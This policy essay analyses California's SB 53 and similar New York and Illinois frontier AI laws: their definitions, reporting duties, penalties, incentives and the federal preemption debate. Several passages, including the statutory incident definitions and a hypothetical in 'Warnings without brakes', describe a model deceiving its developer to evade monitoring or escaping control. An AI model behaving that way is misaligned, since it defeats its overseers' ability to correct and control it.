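# Do State Frontier AI Laws Such as California's SB 53 Reduce Catastrophic Risk?

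## What the state laws require

U.S. state frontier AI laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report certain serious safety incidents to the government. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Illinois Senate Democrats give ChatGPT and Claude as examples in *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. California enacted the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with the same basic structure.

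All three laws rely mainly on disclosure. None lets officials keep a model off the market for being too dangerous, and none sets a level of safety that models must meet. Supporters think disclosure will still make catastrophes less likely. Some critics expect the laws to produce mostly paperwork, and others think the duties are too weak to matter. Who is right depends a good deal on details such as what has to go wrong before a company must report it.

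### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53 followed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced in the 2024 session. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety protocol before they began training a model and to keep the ability to shut the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess its risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside auditing. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee the field. Developers would also have had to send their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm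 or imminent threats to public safety from models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that safety protocols were necessary and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he wanted rules based on empirical evidence.

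He then convened a panel of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on June 17, 2025, with sections on transparency, third-party risk assessment, whistleblowers, adverse event reporting, and the thresholds for deciding which developers a law should cover. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was intended to put the recommendations into law.

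Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, and a duty to disclose whether the developer could still shut its model down. The final law includes neither. The committee's September analysis, *SB 53* (2025), attributes the removal of the audits and many other cuts to opponents' concerns. Among those other cuts, legislators lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also made assessments of models in internal use confidential, where earlier drafts had made them public.

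Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety and transparency, and reports that Newsom presented it as a blueprint for other states. Like the vetoed bill, SB 53 selects models by the computing power used to develop them and ignores where people use them, which Newsom had criticized in 2024. Legislators conceded part of his point in the law's findings, which say that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary.

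### Whom SB 53 covers, and what it counts as catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train such a model, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

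Revenue here means sales, so a developer that has raised billions from investors but sold little does not count as a large frontier developer, however capable its model is. The requirements for a safety framework and risk summaries, and the civil penalties, apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report on each model, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers, but the statute provides no civil penalty for breaching the first three duties. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature each year on whether these definitions still fit, but only the Legislature can change them.

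Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning in the statute than in ordinary speech. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. And the incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

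- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or its user.

The definition covers a weapon even when a human does most of the work and the model only advises, but it covers a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful supervision. A billion-dollar attack in which a criminal gang closely directs the model would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, unless the model also evaded its developer's or user's control. Losses that build up over many small incidents do not count, nor does a fall in a company's share price. The statute also excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form, risks from lawful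 activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

The second important definition is that of a critical safety incident, the event that a developer must report. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training; whoever holds them can run the model.)
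2. A catastrophic risk, as defined above, materializes and does harm.
3. The developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its own developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test meant to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

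The first three kinds all require that harm has already occurred. If a thief copies the weights of an unreleased model and the company notices a week later, before anyone is hurt, the company has no duty to report the theft as an incident of the first kind. If a model escapes its developer's control and destroys property but injures nobody, the third kind does not apply, and on the natural reading the second applies only if the damage reaches the billion-dollar threshold. Only reports of the fourth kind can warn the state before harm occurs, and the developer is the first to judge whether a model's deception shows a materially higher risk.

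Legislators added the conditions of harm late, over the summer of 2025, according to the committee's September analysis. The July version of the bill made any unauthorized access to model weights reportable, counted loss of control that damaged property, and had no "materially increased" test for deception. The law's whistleblower section still uses a broader definition of an incident, which includes weight theft that damages property and covers foundation models below the computing threshold.

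### The duties, one by one

The main requirement of SB 53 is a safety framework, called a "frontier AI framework" in the statute. Every large frontier developer must write one, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters. These include the thresholds for deciding that a model can cause a catastrophe, the safeguards the company then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. They also include its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased weights against theft, and its handling of risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

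The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to the Assembly committee, so each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and a framework that promises little can still satisfy the law. A company that fails to comply with its own framework, however, violates the law, and the attorney general can take it to court. Before 2026 the same promises were voluntary, so a careful lawyer might now advise a company to promise less.

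Companies may change their frameworks and must review them at least once a year. If a change is material, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of making it. The rule applies whether the change tightens or removes a safeguard, and it does not require anyone's approval. A company can therefore operate under a weaker framework for up to 30 days before the public learns of it.

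The second public document is the transparency report, which every frontier developer must publish before or when it makes a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, supported languages, forms of output, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can include all of this in the system card or model card, the technical document that commonly accompanies a new model. Companies may redact both the framework and the transparency report as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must explain the redactions as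 far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years.

The law requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model to third parties. A model can therefore write code or run experiments inside the company for months without one. Large frontier developers must, however, send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal for these summaries and for incident reports. Both kinds of document are exempt from the public records law, so outsiders cannot check what the summaries contain.

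Frontier developers, large or small, must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If a developer finds that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The reporting form need only cover the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved. Members of the public can file reports as well. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. It can pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and from January 1, 2027 it must produce an anonymized yearly summary. The statute does not empower Cal OES to order a developer to fix or withdraw a model. Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule to replace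 its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent.

The law also bars companies from silencing or punishing certain employees, chiefly those who work on the risk of such incidents. These employees may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. Large frontier developers must offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

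Frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Unlike the reporting duties, this ban extends beyond the documents that the law requires, so a misleading statement in a blog post or interview could violate it.

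Large frontier developers that violate their duties face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a negligible share for the biggest technology companies. If the penalty deters developers at all, it is probably because a lawsuit brings publicity and scrutiny.

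### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

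Those amendments, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original provisions, including the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, and replaced them with a near copy of SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, calls the required frameworks and transparency reports identical in the two states, which is almost right. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten matters, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them, and a strict regulator could interpret New York's wording as requiring more.

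New York's regulator is also better placed to be strict than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large frontier developers, administers the act and can write rules, including further reporting or publication requirements. A developer needs the office's agreement to set its own timetable for internal-use summaries, whereas in California it only has to inform Cal OES. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their major owners and contact persons before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This resembles a licence, but the office checks the company's identity without assessing the safety of its model.

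Illinois became the third state to enact such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the act's requirement for a yearly independent audit as the significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The act otherwise keeps California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident.

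| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended in March 2026 | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; exemption for academic research at the state's accredited universities | Same thresholds |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
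| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline for publishing a changed framework | 30 days, with justification | 30 days, with justification | 30 days, with justification |
| Regulator | Cal OES receives reports; attorney general enforces | Office in the Department of Financial Services, with rulemaking power; attorney general sues for the main penalties | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general, who enforces |
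| Mandatory outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty for breach of the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |

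The shorter deadline may matter less than when the reporting period starts. In California it starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, but the statute does not define discovery. In New York and Illinois it starts once the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for a long internal inquiry into whether the event qualifies. Both states adopted California's four kinds of incident, however, so a theft of weights that has hurt nobody is not reportable as a theft in any of the three states.

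The Illinois audit is the one new instrument here, but its scope is limited. The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety, must have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot be paid according to the result. The developer must give the auditor access to its unredacted documents, though it may require that they be reviewed on its premises and restrict note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor mainly assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's provisions on frameworks and transparency, and must also assess its internal controls. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework's thresholds are sensible or whether the model is safe, so a company could receive a favorable audit by keeping undemanding commitments.

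Much of what the other state laws require changes little for a company already subject to California's. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish the framework that Illinois will require in 2028, and people in any state can read it online. As of early December 2026, only SB 53 is in force, so any evidence so far of how such laws affect companies comes from California's law and covers less than a year. The first yearly summary of incidents from Cal OES is not due before January 2027.

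### Compliance, conduct and risk

Whether these laws reduce catastrophic risk depends on whether firms comply, whether complying changes what they do, and whether those changes make a catastrophe less likely.

A large frontier developer complies with the law if it posts its framework on time, covers all ten matters and files its summaries with Cal OES. Whether the law changed its conduct depends on what the company would have done without the law. The legislators found that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, and justified the law on the ground that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. If a company would have published the same document anyway, its compliance is no evidence that the law had an effect. The law would have changed conduct if, for example, a company postponed a release because it had publicly committed to a test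 it had not yet finished, or kept a safeguard because removing it would have meant publishing a justification.

A law can change what a company does without reducing the risk. The company might add a filter that a determined attacker can bypass in an afternoon, or move its best safety researchers from running experiments to writing reports. To show that the law reduced risk, one would have to show that the added test or retained safeguard impedes some way of causing mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and that the company did not give up something more useful in exchange.

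The drafters of SB 53 seem to have recognized this gap. They said they intended to increase transparency, and added that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". New York's legislators repeated that sentence almost word for word. SB 53 nonetheless contains no general duty of due care. It penalizes a company for filing an incident report one day after the 15-day deadline, even if the delay adds no risk, but not for building a hazardous model while following a weak framework and describing it honestly.

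## How disclosure could lower catastrophic risk, and how it could fail

SB 53 does not require developers to make their models safer, so it can reduce risk only indirectly. For that to happen, a duty must produce information or a commitment, someone with the power to act must receive it, that person must act, and the action must prevent harm that would otherwise have occurred.

A worked example shows how fast the effect shrinks along the chain. It is purely illustrative, since nobody has measured any of these numbers. Suppose that 70 percent of the catastrophic risk from AI arises in firms the law covers. Within those firms, the duty surfaces 30 percent of the warning signs that would otherwise have stayed hidden. The people who receive them act on 30 percent, and 30 percent of their actions succeed. The share of all risk that the law removes is then

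0.70 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0189,

or about 1.9 percent. None of the four numbers looks hopeless by itself, which is why it is easy to expect too much of a law like this.

The weak links limit how much disclosure can reduce risk. Even a reporting duty that surfaced every warning sign in every covered firm would remove only 6.3 percent of the risk, because recipients would ignore most of the warnings and most of their responses would fail. Ten extra percentage points also help more on a weak link than on a strong one, raising the share of risk removed to 2.5 percent if added to one of the 30 percent links, but to 2.2 percent if added to the coverage figure. To reach 15 percent, legislators would have to double all three weak links.

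Even a 1.9 percent reduction in risk could be worthwhile. If a catastrophe that killed a million people had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, cutting that risk by 1.9 percent would save about 190 lives a year on average, enough to justify a fair amount of compliance work. The calculation also leaves out some benefits, such as a company fixing a problem before it has to be reported. But it assumes that the law does no harm, and several of the objections below are that it does.

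Coverage may be the strongest link in the example, but the law can still miss potentially risky models. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's latest models fell below the law's computing threshold. Tests by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had indicated that those models were far easier to hijack than similar American ones.

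### Four routes from a duty to a safer model

Disclosure could lower risk most directly through the safety framework. A large developer must follow its own framework, so each test or safeguard it writes down becomes binding. Most of the benefit would come inside the company, well before any lawsuit. An engineer who wants to delay a launch until a promised test is finished can point to a legal obligation rather than just a company policy. But someone outside the company has to notice a broken promise, and that is rarely possible from published documents. The audits that legislators cut from SB 53 might have helped outsiders detect violations.

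Disclosure could also lower risk through pressure from customers and the public. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Governor Newsom's working group predicted a "race to the top" in which companies disclose their safety measures, outsiders verify them, and a company that falls short stands out and attracts scrutiny. The group also favored public disclosure over private filings in many cases because journalists, academics and civic groups are often the first to spot harm from a technology. Customers, however, may apply little pressure over catastrophic risks. A bank choosing a model wants to know whether it works and whether it leaks data. It has little reason to pay more for a model that would refuse to help a stranger make a pathogen, because most of the victims would be people who never bought anything from the developer. Insurers, investors and prospective employees may push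 harder than customers because they bear part of the loss or care about the company's reputation.

Incident reports also let officials discover kinds of harm that nobody thought to list in advance, and they can expose weaknesses that several companies share. The working group noted that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, often works on other developers' models too. One company's report could therefore protect another's users. But Cal OES may forward reports only to public officials, so a rival with the same flaw might learn of it only from the anonymized annual summary.

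Reporting systems often miss incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence of low compliance even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. It suggests that such systems work best where companies and regulators both want the problem found, or where the law gives those who report some protection. It also recommends starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, reviewing it often, and considering whether to give agencies the authority to widen it. SB 53 defines reportable events narrowly but leaves any widening to the Legislature. When the law passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that the high bar for reporting lightens the burden on companies but may leave governments less able to address future harms.

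The last route is whistleblowing by employees. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and the working group observed that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. SB 53 makes it illegal for large developers to breach their own frameworks, so a covered employee who reports a breach is now reporting a violation of law. Employees can therefore give the attorney general information it lacks about what the company actually did. This route is narrow, however, because the law mainly protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents.

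### The case for gathering evidence first

Supporters usually start from the "evidence dilemma", a phrase the working group borrowed from an international scientific report on AI safety. Legislators who act early may impose useless rules, but if they wait for proof that a risk is real, that proof may come from a disaster. Supporters therefore propose laws that produce evidence, which legislators can use to decide what to do next.

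*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took no position on any bill. It described transparency as a means to an end, and "often insufficient" without some way to verify what companies disclose. But it also argued that the industry is immature enough that companies could disclose much more without giving up much security, innovation or commercial advantage, partly because they already produce much of the information for their own use.

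In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, applied the same reasoning to SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026). The report's main claim is that the law generates evidence about AI risks to inform future policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and says California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

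Some of the people who made the earlier case developed it further here, so this is not a second, independent opinion. Singer was a lead writer of both reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first, contributed to the second and has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates. Another contributor, Michael Chen, now works at Cal OES. The description of the law is also a little generous. Cal OES relies on developers' submissions and tips from the public, with no outside audit and, so far, little verification.

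If SB 53 is valuable mainly for the evidence it produces, more steps lie between the law and any reduction in risk. A legislature has to read the evidence and pass a better law, and that law has to take effect before the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. The claim that SB 53 reduces risk also becomes harder to refute, because a year with no visible gain in safety is what one would expect from a law meant to inform later ones. A fair test, in a few years, would be whether its supporters can name a decision that relied on something only these reports revealed. That could include a decision to regulate less, since evidence that a feared risk is small would also be useful.

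### Would companies disclose anyway?

Some critics reply that California wrote existing practice into law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), supports them. It compared six state bills with European rules and voluntary industry commitments, and found that the most demanding bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. Twenty leading AI companies had signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, well before any state acted.

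One theorem suggests that honest companies would disclose information without a law requiring it. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that, under certain conditions, buyers can infer low quality from a seller's silence. Suppose ten sellers have products with qualities from 1 to 10, and buyers can't see the quality but will pay for what they expect. If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average, 5.5, so sellers 6 to 10 gain by proving that their products are better. Buyers then know that the remaining products range from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers 4 and 5 disclose too. The average among the rest drops to 2, so seller 3 discloses, and then seller 2 does the same. Only seller 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer that its product is the worst.

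The result depends on sellers being able to prove their quality cheaply, and on buyers knowing that sellers have the information and caring enough about it to change what they pay. Catastrophic risk meets none of these conditions very well. Companies have no agreed measure for proving that a model is unlikely to help cause a mass killing. A company that says nothing about a danger may never have tested for it. The people who stand to lose most are outsiders who buy nothing. The record up to 2024 also suggests that the theorem does not fit this case well. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses as a key source, scored 14 major developers that year. They averaged 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about how they reduced them.

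The objection is strong against the claim that the law made leading companies start writing frameworks, but weaker against other claims. A company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Under SB 53 a company can still weaken its framework, but it must explain the change and can't take the document down. The law also requires confidential reports to the state, which go beyond voluntary publication. Any effect is therefore likely to be largest on companies that lagged behind, and on leading companies when competition gives them a reason to do less on safety.

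### Vaguer promises and fewer tests

More worryingly, the law could make things worse by discouraging companies from making precise safety promises. A company might promise not to release a model if it helps more than a given share of novices through a dangerous laboratory procedure. A court could tell whether the company kept that promise. If the company instead promised "safeguards appropriate to the risk", hardly any conduct would violate it. Before 2026, a company could make the precise promise without risking a penalty. Now it risks one, and it can avoid nearly all of that risk by making the vague promise instead. If enough companies rewrite their frameworks this way, the law will be enforcing promises that require little of them.

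Supporters can answer that vagueness also has disadvantages for companies. Frameworks are public, so researchers can compare them and embarrass the companies with the emptiest ones, and a company that replaces a number with a vaguer term must explain the change. Legislators can also demand detail directly, as New York's did, and the regulator there can write rules. California still has to decide how much detail to require, according to Ziosi and colleagues. These answers show that companies have some reason to avoid vagueness, but not that frameworks will stay precise. Researchers have begun to measure whether frameworks have become vaguer since 2025.

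The same incentive could also discourage companies from testing for dangerous capabilities. A company that never looks for a dangerous capability has no risk assessment to summarize and may never discover an incident it would have to report. Companies would have the most reason to avoid testing for the hazards most likely to produce bad news. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because a careless company and one with a safe model could both publish reports with little in them.

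SB 53 partly guards against this. The framework must explain how the company assesses its models, so a company that skips a test it promised breaks the law, though it can choose not to promise the test in the first place. Keeping incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential also makes honesty less risky for companies. Outsiders also test some models, whether or not the developer wants to know the results. By mid-2026, CAISI had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CSIS. The working group had also suggested rewarding tests, for instance by excusing a developer from some reporting duties if it tests sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. California did not adopt that idea, which would have made testing less burdensome for developers than not testing.

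### Rivals who can see each other

Disclosure could also make a race more dangerous. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and only the first matters. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take, from none (0) to full (1). Precautions slow a team down, but the fewer the winner has taken, the more likely a disaster. The model also includes a number called enmity for how much the teams' goals differ. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

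When everyone's skill is public, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. Let Δ be the lead over the second team, in units where full safety costs 1, and let *e* be enmity. The leader's level of safety is

*s* = Δ / *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader takes 40 percent of full precautions and runs a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it took more, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. The race is safer when teams don't know how skilled they or their rivals are. With two teams, enmity of 1, and skill spread evenly between 0 and 2, teams that don't know anyone's skill, including their own, take full precautions. If all skills are public, the chance of disaster averages about 42 percent.

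This objection applies less to SB 53 than it would to a stronger law. In the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model, the dangerous information is about capability, while SB 53 mainly requires information about safety. The two overlap, because a company that reports crossing a threshold for help with biological weapons reveals something about how capable its AI system is. But the public report appears when the system is released, and by then rivals can try it themselves. The summaries of internal-use assessments, which could reveal how far ahead an unreleased system is, stay confidential. Legislators had planned to make those assessments public, and the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model supports their decision to drop that plan.

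The model also leaves out the response supporters are counting on, because its teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other's. If companies could see that a rival was holding back a release to finish its tests, some might be willing to do the same. That requires disclosures that rivals can believe, which depends on verification.

### Warnings without brakes

Suppose that a developer truthfully tells Cal OES that its new model has deceived the company's own engineers to avoid monitoring, and that the company intends to keep using it. The developer has met its duty to report, but Cal OES can only forward the report, not halt the model, and the attorney general may have no case if the company is following its own framework. Some scholars use the term "transparency washing" for the general problem of pursuing disclosure as a substitute for change. The working group accepted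 that disclosure cannot by itself undo or prevent harm and recommended a concrete plan for using what companies disclose, but SB 53 sets no trigger for action after Cal OES reviews a report.

Disclosure could still lower risk because other people have the power to restrict dangerous models, or can acquire it. Events in 2026 show that officials can act quickly on new information. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House had opposed regulating frontier AI, but it then considered having the government review the most capable models before release, according to CSIS. In June, it settled on a voluntary scheme. That month the federal government also issued an export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a U.S. citizen.

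That episode supports the theory but also shows its weakest point. Officials learned of a hazard and responded within weeks, and one of the responses had legal force. But they learned of it because a company chose to limit a release, not because of a state reporting law, and the review that might have caught the next dangerous model ended up optional. A power to stop a release would mostly raise the share of actions that succeed in the worked example. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed such a power in a bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

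### States or Congress?

All of this assumes that states can keep writing these laws, but many people in Washington want Congress to preempt state law by overriding it with a federal one. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI Framework*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework would help only if it preempts state law, because a patchwork of state rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". A federal law would also send reports to officials who know more about weapons and can do more with a warning than a state emergency office can.

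The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety than for AI law in general. States have introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, but the three frontier laws overlap so much that a developer complying with one already does much of what the others require. California's law also allows for an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. In contrast to the patchwork argument, CSIS says Congress should treat the states as a resource because they are testing ideas it can borrow.

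Defenders of state laws add that Congress has not passed a substitute. Roll Call reported that no federal bill had a critical mass of support in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies "can self-regulate", and President Trump called fears of AI wiping out humanity a hoax. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

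The most detailed attempt at a bargain came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, released on June 4. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use and deploy them. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

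The draft was similar to SB 53. It had the same $500 million revenue threshold, a similar definition of catastrophic risk and a similar public framework, but its penalties were up to $1 million per day rather than per violation. Critics objected less to these duties than to the limits the draft would place on state laws. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the bill would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling and stop states from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, also an advocacy group, said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

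Three years is a long time to freeze the rules for frontier AI. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and its supporters say its main product is evidence for better laws later. A preemption clause would leave Congress as the only body able to regulate frontier development in response to that evidence, just as it began to arrive. But if the federal duties are as strong as California's and apply everywhere, the country loses little in the meantime and may gain a recipient for the disclosures that has real power. The effect of preemption therefore largely depends on how closely a federal law would match the state laws it displaced, and on whether Congress would update it.

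Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor on July 23, the *FRONTIER Act* (LegiScan, 2026), which was referred to two House committees. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. These areas are the core of the existing state laws, and the bill would stop other states from copying Illinois's audit requirement.

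The Trump administration has meanwhile used a December 2025 executive order to create a Justice Department task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and has threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, contends that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

After the November 2026 elections, Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard could follow, though they do not expect the patchwork of state laws to end. On November 19 Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. That would answer most of Carson's complaint, but someone, probably a judge, would have to decide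 whether a state law with a 72-hour deadline and a narrow definition of an incident protects people more than a federal law with a longer deadline and a broader definition.

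## What studies of published safety frameworks find

Companies' safety frameworks are public and many are older than SB 53, so researchers should be able to see whether companies have responded to the law with vaguer promises. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Two studies have since examined all twelve companies' frameworks in detail, one scoring what they contain and the other tracking how companies revise them.

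### What companies had promised before the law

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI scored each framework against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum level it will accept for each type of risk, for example as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. A framework scored 0 percent if it never mentioned this, 25 if it addressed it partially, and 75 if it covered it in substantial detail. Firm commitments earned more than phrases like "we may consider". The overall score was a weighted average in which four areas counted equally: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance.

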